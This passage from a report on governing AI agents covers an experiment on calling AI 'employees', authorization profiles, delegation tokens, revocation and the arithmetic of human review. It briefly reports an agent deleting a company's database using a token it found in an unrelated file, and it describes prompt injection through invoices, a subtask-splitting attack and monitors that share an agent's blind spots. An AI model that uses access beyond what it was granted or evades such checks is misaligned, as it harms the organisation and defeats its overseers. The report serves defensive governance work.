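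Wiles told HCAMag that the managers were "kicking it down the road" because they already felt the work wasn't their job. The researchers call this a "hot potato" effect, according to a blog post by Heil (2026) that shares the paper's title, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They suggest that asking for another review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone, which may reduce her share of the blame.

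A more charitable explanation is that more managers recognised they were likely to miss errors when the AI was labelled an employee. Even with the tool label, the average manager in the subgroup caught only 37% of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right choice. With the AI-employee label, managers checked less well, but they made the right choice about whether to ask roughly 17 percentage points more often.

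More reviews might make up for the weaker checking. If a second reviewer caught 37% of the remaining errors, the two reviews together would catch about 49% of all errors under either label. With the tool label, the manager catches 37% of the errors and half of the documents get a second review. With the AI-employee label, the manager catches only 30%, but 72% of the documents get a second review. The company would therefore need 44% more second reviews under the AI-employee label to get the same quality. If the second reviewer also knew that an "AI employee" had written the drafts, and caught only 30% of the remaining errors, the total under that label would fall to about 45%. The experiment ended before any second review, so it cannot settle which case is more realistic.

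### What the subgroup result can support

Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, they can attribute the difference within the subgroup to the account each manager read. But they did not randomly assign managers to organisations, so the result doesn't show that putting agents on a chart makes managers careless. Organisations that list agents tend to be larger, and their participants were less senior, with 43% ranked as managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% elsewhere. The researchers checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily use of AI explained the pattern and found that none did, but these checks did not cover seniority.

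A significant result in one subgroup is also weaker evidence than the same result in a whole sample, because researchers can divide a sample in many ways. If a label had no effect and they tried ten independent divisions, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers can guard against this by announcing their main comparisons in advance. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts, and Heil notes that this division was not the primary one the researchers had registered. They do have a reason for dividing the sample this way, since the phrase "AI employee" may mean little to a manager who has never seen one on a chart.

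The subgroup is small as well. If it made up the same 23% of the experiment as of the survey, it contained about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The standard errors in the study give a rough idea of the uncertainty:

| Outcome | How much the label's effect differed between organisations that list agents and the rest | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 8 points lower | 1 to 16 points lower |
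| Requests for another review | 25 points higher | 8 to 42 points higher |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 10 points lower | 20 points lower to slightly higher |

The evidence is strongest for the extra requests and weakest for the shift in accountability, where the interval is compatible with no difference. The study is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more managers from organisations that list agents. It also gives those organisations a reason to check how carefully their own managers review agents' work. It provides little evidence about the majority of organisations, which list no agents.

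### Sixteen, seventeen or eighteen per cent

Most of the detailed figures above come from a March 2026 draft that the researchers marked as preliminary. The draft reports a 16% fall in accuracy, and HCAMag gives the same figure from the version published in July. Heil, writing in November, reports 17% fewer errors detected. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, gives 18%.

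The figures probably differ because they measure different things. F1 fell by 0.069 from 0.44, which gives the 16% figure. Recall, the share of errors caught, fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. A summary that refers to "18% fewer errors" is probably based on recall, and a small change in the analysis could explain the difference between 18% and 19%.

Omitting the subgroup matters much more than the difference between 18% and 16%. BCG's summary attributes the 18% to a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning the subgroup. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, likewise writes that "people" caught 18% fewer errors. A reader would naturally take this as the average for everyone, but the average effect was close to zero. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy), explains that the differences were insignificant overall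 and that the 16% applies to the subgroup.

### Perceived and enforceable accountability

Managers in the subgroup assigned about 27% of the accountability to ALEX-3, but nobody can hold ALEX-3 to account. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between where people place responsibility and where anyone can impose consequences. One manager told them that nobody would penalise the AI or withhold its bonus, "but it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Staff at another company respond to errors by asking why Kevin, their agent, made a mistake.

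Suppose the invoice agent recommends paying a false invoice for €7,200 and the finance manager approves it. She feels 42% accountable, and assigns 27% of the accountability to the agent and the rest to her colleagues and superiors. The finance director can still demand just as much of her, but she may have checked the invoice as though more than half the risk were somebody else's.

Calling the agent a tool doesn't remove the gap. Managers in the subgroup who believed they had used an AI tool themselves still assigned it 19% of the accountability, and those in other organisations assigned it 12%. This is a problem for the tool view, which holds that responsibility stays clear when the agent is an instrument. Some managers may have meant to hold the people who built or bought the system accountable, which would be reasonable, but the figures don't distinguish this from blaming the software.

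By contrast, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) concludes that merely pairing an employee with AI can make that person seem mainly responsible, even when this is unwarranted. The two findings are compatible if a manager feels less responsible for an agent's work while other people hold her more responsible for it. She would then check the work too little and take more than her share of the blame for its mistakes. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports on a study from the Wharton business school in which managers said it was unclear who should be responsible when AI systems go wrong.

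### What the experiment means for a third category

Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an "AI employee" as neither a tool nor a human worker. In organisations that list agents, managers held it more accountable than a tool but checked its work less well than they checked a tool's or a person's. This supports the idea that some managers think of agents as a third category. It is not evidence that the category works, because these managers had none of the special controls that would justify it.

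The evidence on delegated authority is firmer because it comes from the whole sample rather than a subgroup. When asked how much authority an assistant like the one in the experiment should have, about 42% of managers who saw the tool label would let it make at least some decisions without human intervention. The human label raised this to about 66%. The AI-employee label raised it to only about 48%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the tool label. When managers decide how much to delegate, they seem to see an "AI employee" as closer to a tool than to a person.

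The label also didn't bring the benefits that the employee view predicts. Managers were more willing to coach a human employee than an AI tool, but calling the AI an employee didn't significantly change their willingness to coach it. According to Kropp, companies had hoped that presenting agents as staff would make employees more willing to accept them. In the experiment, it had no significant effect on managers' desire to adopt AI, although around 90% already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. One manager told the researchers that putting AI on the organisation chart would make people feel easily replaceable.

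The researchers changed what managers read about the author of a document. They did not test job descriptions, onboarding or reviews for agents, so the results don't count against those methods. A company could use the ones it finds useful without calling the agent an employee, while telling managers that the work they approve is their own.

Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with a person who is explicitly accountable, setting minimum standards for review, and ensuring that a second review adds to the first instead of replacing it. They have not tested whether these measures would restore the missing care. A follow-up experiment could give every manager the same drafts from ALEX-3 but tell half of them, in one extra sentence, that they personally answer for any error they approve.

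## How an agent's authority is written down, enforced and withdrawn

The payment system will accept any request its settings allow, whether the company calls its invoice agent a tool or an employee. The €5,000 limit therefore has to be both written in a document approved by people and set in the software that releases the money. The company also needs a way to end the agent's authority, on a planned date or within minutes if something goes wrong.

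### A written profile

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). Developers already publish agent cards, which describe an agent's tools, memory and intended behaviour. The profile adds what an organisation has authorised the agent to do in one workflow. Using the same agent in another workflow, such as answering suppliers' emails, would require a second profile.

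The profile has seven sections. A short one for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Section | Entry for the invoice agent | Who leads on it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Agent INV-01 pays supplier invoices. It does not order goods, negotiate or choose suppliers | Finance manager |
| B. Operating context | Reads the invoice mailbox, purchase orders and supplier records; sends requests to the payment system; handles confidential bank details | Finance manager, with IT |
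| C. Authority and consequential events | Alone: matched invoices up to €5,000, within €10,000 per supplier in 30 days and €400,000 a day in total. With a person's approval: all other invoices. Never: adding a supplier or changing bank details | Finance manager, with the risk officer |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The payment system enforces the amounts. The agent has its own login and cannot edit supplier records. Finance and IT can each suspend it | IT |
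| E. Evidence and promotion gates | Passes a test on 3,000 past invoices and 200 false ones. Six months without a serious error before anyone proposes a higher limit | Finance manager, with developers and experienced clerks |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | A log of every payment and referral, an alert if referrals double, and a dated entry for every change | IT |
| G. Sign-offs and review | The finance manager and risk officer sign. They review the profile every three months. Authority ends on 31 December unless they renew it | Risk officer |

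"Consequential events" are actions with serious legal, financial or other effects. For each one, section C records whether it is reversible, who must approve it and where it goes if it needs a more senior decision. A "promotion gate" is the evidence the company wants before it extends the agent's authority.

Staff complete the profile in stages. While designing the agent, they settle sections A to C and plan the controls and tests. Before launch, they build the controls, test the agent in a copy of the real systems where it can do no lasting harm, switch on the monitoring and collect the signatures. After launch, they keep the log current and revise the other sections as they learn more. The named approvers must accept the work from each stage before it goes further.

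The World Economic Forum's playbook lets each organisation choose how often to review an agent's profile. It also says that some events should trigger a fresh approval, such as new tools, wider authority, an incident or a drift in the agent's behaviour. It treats a new model as an improvement, which needs fresh approval only if the team judges that it affects the agent's mandate. Gray Swan's tests found large differences in behaviour between models, so an organisation would be safer requiring fresh approval for every change of model.

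The profile calls for scheduled reviews rather than an end date, so an agent keeps its authority if everyone forgets a review. An end date would stop the agent even if everyone forgot it, and staff would soon notice that it had stopped, for example because invoices were going unpaid.

Employees who build agents for themselves are unlikely to start by filling in the World Economic Forum's seven-part profile. The Forum would require one once such an agent connects to company systems, works across teams or takes consequential actions, and it lets organisations vary the amount of detail with the risk. It developed the profile from workshops and interviews and calls it an early contribution towards a standard, so companies that adopt it are also testing it.

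### From the document to the payment system

The playbook defines authority as "the permissions granted to act", which blurs the difference between what an agent is allowed to do and what the software lets it do. But its procedure treats the two separately. Section D is complete only when each limit in section C has a technical control enforcing it, and no critical limit may depend solely on another AI system monitoring the agent.

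Some of the invoice agent's limits are easy to enforce. The payment system can reject an unapproved payment above €5,000, and denying the agent's account permission to edit supplier records prevents it from adding a supplier. To enforce the 30-day limit, the payment system must also keep a running total.

The requirement that an invoice match its order is harder to enforce. Software can check that the order exists, names the same supplier and has enough money left on it. But the language model has to assess whether the two documents describe the same work, so no hard control enforces this part of the limit.

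*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limits on the resources an agent can use from limits on its tasks. A company can list its databases and state which ones an agent may read or change, and ordinary software will enforce the list reliably. Tasks are open-ended and hard to list, so people may describe them in ordinary language instead, but a model may misread the description or an attacker may manipulate the model. The paper therefore recommends relying on resource limits for security and treating written task instructions as guidance.

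It also suggests a way to turn limits written in ordinary language into formal rules. A manager writes the limits, a language model translates them, and the manager checks the resulting rules before they take effect. For example, a finance manager might write that the agent may not pay new suppliers, meaning any supplier the company has never paid. The model might produce a rule that blocks only suppliers added in the past 30 days, which would let the agent pay one that has sat unused in the records for a year. She will catch the difference only if she reads the rule closely, and South and colleagues accept that reviewers will miss some errors of this kind.

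### Why an agent needs its own identity

The company could save itself some work by letting the invoice agent log in as the finance manager. The agent could then do everything her account allows, perhaps including making payments of €50,000 and opening salary files. The log would record the agent's payments under her name, so if one turned out to be fraudulent, nobody could tell from the log which of them had made it. IT staff could not suspend the agent without locking her out too.

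When an agent uses a person's login, the system it enters also can't tell that it is dealing with an agent. South and colleagues imagine an agent that uses a doctor's login to enter a medical portal. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens the whole patient file, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the login had identified the agent, the portal could have asked for a person to watch the video.

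*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* is a February 2026 concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It proposes a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. Access systems would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and record its actions under its own identity.

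Much of the paper consists of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how an organisation can grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The invoice agent could reasonably have a permanent identity, with a number for each running copy. The company could then trace a payment to copy 7 and still count the spending of all the copies together.

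The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which announced a NIST conference session. In one of them, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID asked for every agent to have a unique identifier in its environment. SpruceID builds identity software, so it stands to gain from this, but the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also recommends distinct identities for agents, and would extend companies' existing access systems rather than replace them.

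NIST has since reported that companies and their identity suppliers agree on the main point, that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and access rights, bound to the user or system that operates them. NIST also considers existing authorisation methods adequate for many uses of agents. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, summarises the comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invites further ones on a rolling basis. NIST followed this in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post in a series on the subject. NIST plans to produce a practical guide based on working examples in its laboratories, but in November it was still describing the demonstration project as something it planned to do.

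Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that somebody could register an agent properly, let it build a good reputation and then secretly replace its model without invalidating its credentials. They propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and measurements of its behaviour, as well as to its keys and human owner. The behavioural check could catch a replacement that differs in the behaviour measured, but probably not one that behaves normally until it receives a particular invoice.

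### How a token carries authority

Once the invoice agent has an identity, it needs a way to show the payment system what the finance manager has authorised. The usual starting point is OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar service that needs to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline.

OAuth lets a traveller share an airline itinerary with a calendar service without handing over the airline password, which would also let the service cancel flights. The traveller logs in to the airline and agrees that the calendar may read the itinerary. The calendar then receives a token that it presents with each request, even while the traveller is offline. The airline can cancel the token without making the traveller change passwords. OpenID Connect adds to OAuth a similar token that confirms who a person is.

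South and colleagues add two tokens, so that an outside service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents and what it may do. For the invoice agent, the process would run as follows:

1. The finance manager logs in to the company's identity provider, the system that vouches for its users. The provider issues an **ID token** confirming who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the same provider. Its **agent-ID token** gives its identifier and can also describe its model, abilities and known limitations.
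3. She issues a **delegation token** authorising INV-01 to pay matched invoices of up to €5,000 until 31 December. It refers to the other two tokens, states where to check whether she has revoked it, and carries her digital signature.
4. The agent finds an invoice that matches its order and sends the payment system a request with the tokens.
5. The payment system checks the signature, the two identities, the end date and any revocation. It then checks that the request falls within the stated limits, and pays or refuses.

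A digital signature is a code that software computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody changes €5,000 to €50,000 in the token, the signature no longer matches and the payment system rejects the token. The signature proves that somebody used the finance manager's key, but not that she read what she was signing.

Naming the agent in the token also helps if the wrong party obtains the token. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a token in an unrelated file, and the hosting company's system accepted it. Another agent could not use a delegation token issued to INV-01 if the payment system also required agents to prove their identity. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. They cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA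 finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

### A chain from manager to sub-agent

To guard against false bank details, the invoice agent might ask a second agent to check a supplier before it pays. The finance manager delegates to the invoice agent, which delegates part of its authority to the supplier checker:

| Holder | Authority | Lasts until | If the company revokes it |
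|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Approve payments up to €50,000; read all supplier records | She changes jobs | Both agents stop |
| Invoice agent | Pay matched invoices up to €5,000; read all supplier records | 31 December | Both agents stop |
| Supplier checker | Read one supplier's name, tax number and bank details; pay nothing; delegate nothing | Ten minutes after it starts | Only the checker stops |

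When the checker requests a record, the supplier database follows the chain upwards to confirm that the invoice agent authorised the checker, that the finance manager authorised the invoice agent, and that she may read the record herself. Because authority can only shrink along a chain, the database would refuse a request from the checker to change the bank details, even if the invoice agent had instructed it.

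If the checker also works for other departments, it will have its own profile. The World Economic Forum applies the overlap rule to the two profiles, so a checker whose profile excludes bank details could not read them for the invoice agent. The company would have to change the checker's profile or find another way to make the check.

The January 2025 proposal deals mainly with a person delegating to one agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that OAuth handles longer chains of delegation poorly, because each new delegation needs another token nested inside the earlier ones and nobody can change a token's contents once it is issued. This is compatible with NIST's view that existing methods suit many uses, since plenty of agents work without sub-agents.

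Two kinds of solution have appeared this year, one of which improves the tokens. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) surveys several proposals, including a design by Prakash in which each agent can add a link to the chain but cannot rewrite earlier ones. Checking such a token took about 0.05 milliseconds, and the design rejected all 600 attacks in its tests.

*Overlaying Governance* describes the other approach, in which a central service looks up an agent's authority for each request. The service keeps a live map of people, agents, delegations and records. An agent may open a record only if an unbroken chain connects it to a person who may open that record, if it has an active session in the right part of the organisation, and if the record lies within the scope of the delegation. Any change to the map affects the next request. The disadvantage is that every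 system must be able to reach and trust the central service, whereas a system can check a token's signature by itself.

### Revoking authority

Revoking the checker's authority does the least damage. The invoice agent can continue, but it must send any invoice that needs a supplier check to a person. Revoking the invoice agent's authority also stops the checker, because the checker's chain of authority no longer leads back to anyone who may read the records.

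A change of job is easier to overlook. If the finance manager moves to another department on a Friday and IT staff correctly remove her access, both agents lose their authority that evening, and about 800 weekend invoices may be waiting by Monday morning. The company can avoid this by having her successor sign a new delegation before she leaves, which also makes the successor read the limits.

Revocation may also take effect late. A system that checks only a token's signature and end date will accept the token until it expires, even if the manager has revoked it. The number of payments an agent can make in the meantime is at most

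v × T,

where v is its speed and T is the time left on the token. Suppose each token lasts 15 minutes before the agent must renew it. At its normal pace of 400 invoices a day, the agent could make about four payments after the manager revoked its authority. If it were clearing a backlog at 20 invoices a minute, it could make 300. At an average of €750 each, that comes to €225,000.

Tallam describes Parakhin's proposal to limit a token by number of uses instead of by time. If a token allows ten payments before renewal, the agent can make at most ten after revocation, however fast it works. In Parakhin's comparison, this reduced unauthorised actions 120-fold. Tallam concludes that time limits are the wrong design for autonomous agents, but for the invoice agent on an ordinary day, a time limit would do slightly better than a limit of ten uses. The company could use both, so that the token expires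 when either limit is reached. The use limit also applies to each holder separately, so 50 copies with ten payments each could still make 500.

Revoking an agent's authority cannot undo what the agent has already done. Tallam asks what should happen to results that an agent obtained before it lost access. Suppose the checker confirms a supplier's bank details at 10:01, and someone revokes its authority at 10:02 because it has been making mistakes. The invoice agent still has its own authority, so it pays the supplier at 10:03, relying on a check that may be wrong. To prevent this, the company would have to label each result with the authority under which it was produced and make the invoice agent confirm that this authority is still valid before it pays.

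The World Economic Forum says a company that retires an agent for good should remove the agent's credentials, close any automated routes that still feed it work, and hand its tasks to a person or another system. If the agent has several logins, the company must remove all of them. Booth and colleagues are considering a standard called SCIM, which can create, update and remove an identity across many systems at once.

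### Agents that belong to someone else

Suppose now that the supplier checker belongs to a credit bureau. The company's identity provider can confirm the invoice agent's identity, but the bureau has no reason to rely on that confirmation unless the two organisations have already agreed that it should.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents. In a federated setting, several organisations share a set of rules, as they might on a trading platform. In an open setting, no central authority governs the agents. The report finds that with each step from the first setting to the third, more of the necessary controls are outside the deploying organisation's power to apply. The World Economic Forum uses much the same division.

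In the example, the company can still decide which supplier records the bureau's agent may read, but it cannot enforce a rule against the bureau keeping them or passing them on. If the company revokes the token, its own systems will refuse further requests, but the bureau will still have whatever its agent has already read.

South and colleagues offer a partial remedy. The invoice agent describes the job and its limits in ordinary language. The bureau's agent translates this into a precise statement of its access, such as "read the name, tax number and bank details of supplier 2207", and sends it back. The invoice agent or a person approves the statement before the work starts, and the bureau's agent later returns a receipt for what it did. The exchange should catch misunderstandings, but it gives little protection against a dishonest bureau, which could write a false receipt.

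The company may not want outsiders to know all the agent's limits. A supplier that learned of the €5,000 threshold could send invoices for €4,990 to avoid human review. Verifiable credentials are signed statements that a holder can present without always relying on a central provider, and they let the holder disclose only the relevant part. The invoice agent could prove that the company had authorised it to request a credit check without revealing how much it may pay. South and colleagues consider OAuth and OpenID Connect better equipped for revocation and expect many organisations to combine them with verifiable credentials.

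Agents from different organisations may also have conflicting mandates. A supplier's agent might be authorised to offer a 5% discount for same-day payment when the invoice agent is not authorised to accept it. The World Economic Forum identifies this kind of conflict but offers no general rule for resolving it. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their first project. For now, a company is safer dealing with a few known partners under a contract that names a person on each side to settle such conflicts.

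### A record that can reconstruct a payment

Months after a payment, an auditor may ask why the agent made it. The World Economic Forum wants organisations to be able to reconstruct every consequential action from start to finish, including the information and tools the agent used, any approval and the outcome. Booth and colleagues also want logs that nobody can secretly alter and that link each action to a human authorisation. For one of the invoice agent's payments, the record might contain:

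| What the record must establish | Example |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | INV-01, copy 7, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Whose authority it had | The finance manager's delegation of 2 January; version 4 of the profile |
| What information it used | Copies of invoice 88143, order 5120 and the supplier's bank details as they stood at the time |
| What it did | Searched the orders, asked the supplier checker, requested a payment of €3,200 |
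| Which controls applied | Under €5,000; €4,100 of the supplier's 30-day limit already spent; no human approval needed |
| What happened | The payment system released the money at 02:14 and the bank confirmed it |

The record needs copies of the documents, because someone may later amend the order and make a correct payment look wrong. It should also include refusals and referrals. A sudden run of refused requests to edit bank details could be the first sign that someone has hijacked the agent, even if no money has left the company.

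The payment system and the supplier database should each write their part of the record where the agent cannot edit it. The agent's own explanation, like the PocketOS "confession", is useful only as a lead. An auditor cannot always reproduce a decision even from a complete record, because the same model can respond differently to the same documents. But the record will show what information the agent had, what it did and who had authorised it to act.

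### What a valid token does not show

Suppose a department orders 40 chairs for €4,800 and returns 30 of them, but the supplier invoices the full amount. The agent pays because the invoice matches the order, the token is valid, the sum is under the limit and the bank details are correct. The record is complete, but the company has paid €3,600 for chairs it returned.

Every part of the chain of authority worked. The token showed that the finance manager had authorised the agent to make payments of this kind. She wanted it to pay what the company owed, but nothing checked whether the company owed this money. The company could add a rule that the agent must consult the record of returned goods. That would stop it from paying for returned chairs, but not from paying a consultant in full for half the agreed work.

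An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice still has a valid token. Tallam therefore treats authorisation and prompt injection as separate problems, and argues that solving one would not solve the other. Even so, narrow authority limits the damage. An attacker who takes over the supplier checker can misuse one supplier's details for ten minutes, but cannot make a payment.

Actions that are each permitted can also combine to produce a result that nobody authorised. Tallam cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks which together break the organisation's security policy. The attack succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. In the example company, one agent might be allowed to read the amounts paid to a law firm, and another to read the dates of meetings with the firm. An agent that combined the two could reveal a confidential dispute, even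 though each agent had opened only records it was allowed to see.

Some researchers are trying to include the purpose in the check. In PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues that Tallam also surveys, software works out from a task's description which actions each service should expect, and compares the agent's requests with them. In tests, it completed every legitimate task and raised a warning for every injected attack. This would help against a hijacked agent that tried to do something unrelated to its work, but it would not stop the payment for the chairs, because the task describes paying a matched invoice. Someone who knew that 30 of the chairs had been returned would have to catch the error.

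## How people oversee agents that outpace them

A person who checked the invoice for the returned chairs might have stopped the overpayment, but the agent pays up to 400 invoices a day and a person needs about three minutes to check one properly. So the company has to decide which payments people check, and whether they check them before or after the money leaves.

### Four forms of oversight

One way to oversee an agent is to have a person approve each action. For example, the agent prepares every payment and a person releases it. A careful reviewer can stop any error that the documents reveal, such as a wrong price. She will probably miss an invoice for repairs that never happened, or a bill split into five invoices that each look normal. Payments can also go out no faster than she can review them.

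People currently oversee the invoice agent by approving exceptions. Invoices above €5,000 reliably reach a person, but if the agent wrongly decides that a smaller invoice matches its order, nobody sees the mistake.

A supervisor can watch the agent's activity and halt it if something looks wrong. If the agent pays invoices, for example, she may notice a pattern across them, such as a run of payments to one new supplier. But a payment takes seconds, so the one that alarmed her has usually gone through by the time she halts the agent. Holding payments for a few hours before release would give her more time.

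Reviewers can audit payments after they are completed. They can find patterns that emerge slowly, recover money from honest suppliers and correct the agent's instructions to prevent a repeat of an error, but they cannot prevent the original error.

IMDA uses a similar scale in Singapore's framework for agents. It ranges from agents that need a person to approve every action they propose to agents that act without approval, though people may audit their work later. A company can combine forms of oversight, for example by approving large payments and auditing small ones.

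### The arithmetic of review

Checking 400 invoices a day at three minutes each takes 20 hours, well over half the combined working time of the four clerks who did the job before the agent.

A random 5% sample contains 20 invoices and takes one hour. Suppose that four of the day's 400 payments are wrong. The chance that all four are among the 380 that nobody reviews is

(380 × 379 × 378 × 377) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.81.

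The sample therefore includes at least one wrong payment on only about 19% of days. If reviewers notice half of the errors they see, they catch at least one on about 10% of days. Half may be an overestimate, since one group of managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues caught only 37% of the planted errors.

The company would have to review a sample of 211 invoices, which takes more than ten hours, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. Even if reviewers read all 400, they would catch only two of the four on average.

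Random sampling is better at catching repeated errors than one-off ones. If an agent makes the same payment error four times a day, reviewers who sample 5% of payments will take about ten days on average to catch one, by which time the company will have made roughly 40 wrong payments. After 30 days, they have about a 95% chance of having caught at least one. A single false invoice has a 2.5% chance of being caught.

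### Choosing cases by risk

Reviewers can find more errors in the same hour if they know where errors are likely. Suppose a simple rule picks out 40 of the day's invoices because the supplier is new, the bank details have changed or the amount is just under €5,000, and that three of the day's four wrong payments are in this group.

| How reviewers choose 20 invoices | Chance of seeing at least one wrong payment | Chance of noticing one, if they notice half of those they see | Chance of seeing the wrong payment outside the risky group |
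|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 400 | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| All from the 40 risky ones | 88% | 58% | 0% |
| 15 risky ones and 5 at random from the rest | 77% | 47% | 1.4% |

The improvement depends entirely on the rule. The invoice for the returned chairs came from an ordinary supplier, was for an ordinary amount and matched its order, so this rule would probably have missed it every time. A fraudster who learns the rule can also avoid it.

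If reviewers look only at risky invoices, they learn nothing about the other 360 each day. Checking five of those at random each day would help a little. After 30 days and 150 checks without an error, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of those invoices were wrong, assuming its reviewers noticed every error they saw. That could still mean about seven wrong invoices a day.

Another program or agent, rather than a fixed rule, can choose which cases people review. An automated monitor can look at every payment, but somebody has to check the monitor. If it runs on the same model as the agent, it may overlook the same mistakes. The company could test it with invoices known to be false, especially after a change of model, and have people review a small random sample of the payments it passed.

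### How carefully people check

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily. IMDA expects it to become a bigger concern as agents improve, because people are more inclined to trust a system that has been reliable. For example, a reviewer who has just approved 500 correct payments is more likely to miss an incorrect one.

Doubts about human reviewers predate today's agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribed such oversight. He argued that people were largely unable to provide it, and that the policies made faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight worked before they relied on it.

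Coding agents provide newer evidence because they ask for permission so often. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He prefers Anthropic's automated alternative but notes that it still fails to prevent some harmful actions.

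A security newsletter, Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. Most requests to edit a file or run a test are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the requests they should have refused.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.

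Anthropic's interpretation is that, as people gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in. The figures fit this, but they could have other explanations. People who trust the agent may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, and some users may simply have got round to changing the default settings. The study also doesn't measure how many errors users missed. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

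When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people give the least oversight to work in which mistakes may be hardest to spot.

The agent can make up for some of this by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But an agent is unlikely to ask about an invoice it has confidently misread.

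Only 0.8% of the 998,481 sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, whereas a finance department cannot so easily recover a payment made to a fraudster. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover only Anthropic's models. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

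### Singapore's framework

IMDA published its framework in January 2026, released version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again in June. The framework is voluntary and is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. In May a member of parliament asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. Singapore's digital ministry described it as guidance in its written answer (MDDI, 2026).

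The framework has had the same four parts since IMDA's first version: limiting the risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

A company should first ask whether a task suits an agent at all, considering how serious a mistake would be and how likely it is. A mistake is more serious if, for example, the agent has access to sensitive data or people can't reverse its actions. It is more likely if the task is complex, or if the agent has more autonomy or more exposure to outside material. Like South and colleagues, IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to written instructions.

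At Dayos, the automation company whose agent resets passwords, 60% of IT requests need no engineer, 30% need an engineer's approval, and 10% are off limits to the agent. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels by factors such as what they may do and how closely people supervise them. Lower-level agents get a quick review, while higher-level ones need closer scrutiny. By default, MSD also restricts agents that come with purchased software to working within that software.

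**Approval points.** The part on accountability covers who does what inside the organisation and when an agent must wait for a person. IMDA suggests four kinds of approval point, which are also unchanged since January:

| Kind of action | IMDA's examples | A possible rule for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in medicine or law | A person approves payments above €5,000 |
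| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data; sending messages; making payments | A person approves the first payment to a new bank account |
| Unusual | Opening a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | A person approves an invoice for three times the supplier's usual amount |
| Chosen by the user | Purchases above an amount that the user sets | A department head asks to see every bill from one builder |

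IMDA says only that approval points "can include" irreversible actions, so the company has to judge which payments would be hardest to recover. If it required approval for every irreversible action, a person would have to check every payment, which would bring back the 20 hours of daily review.

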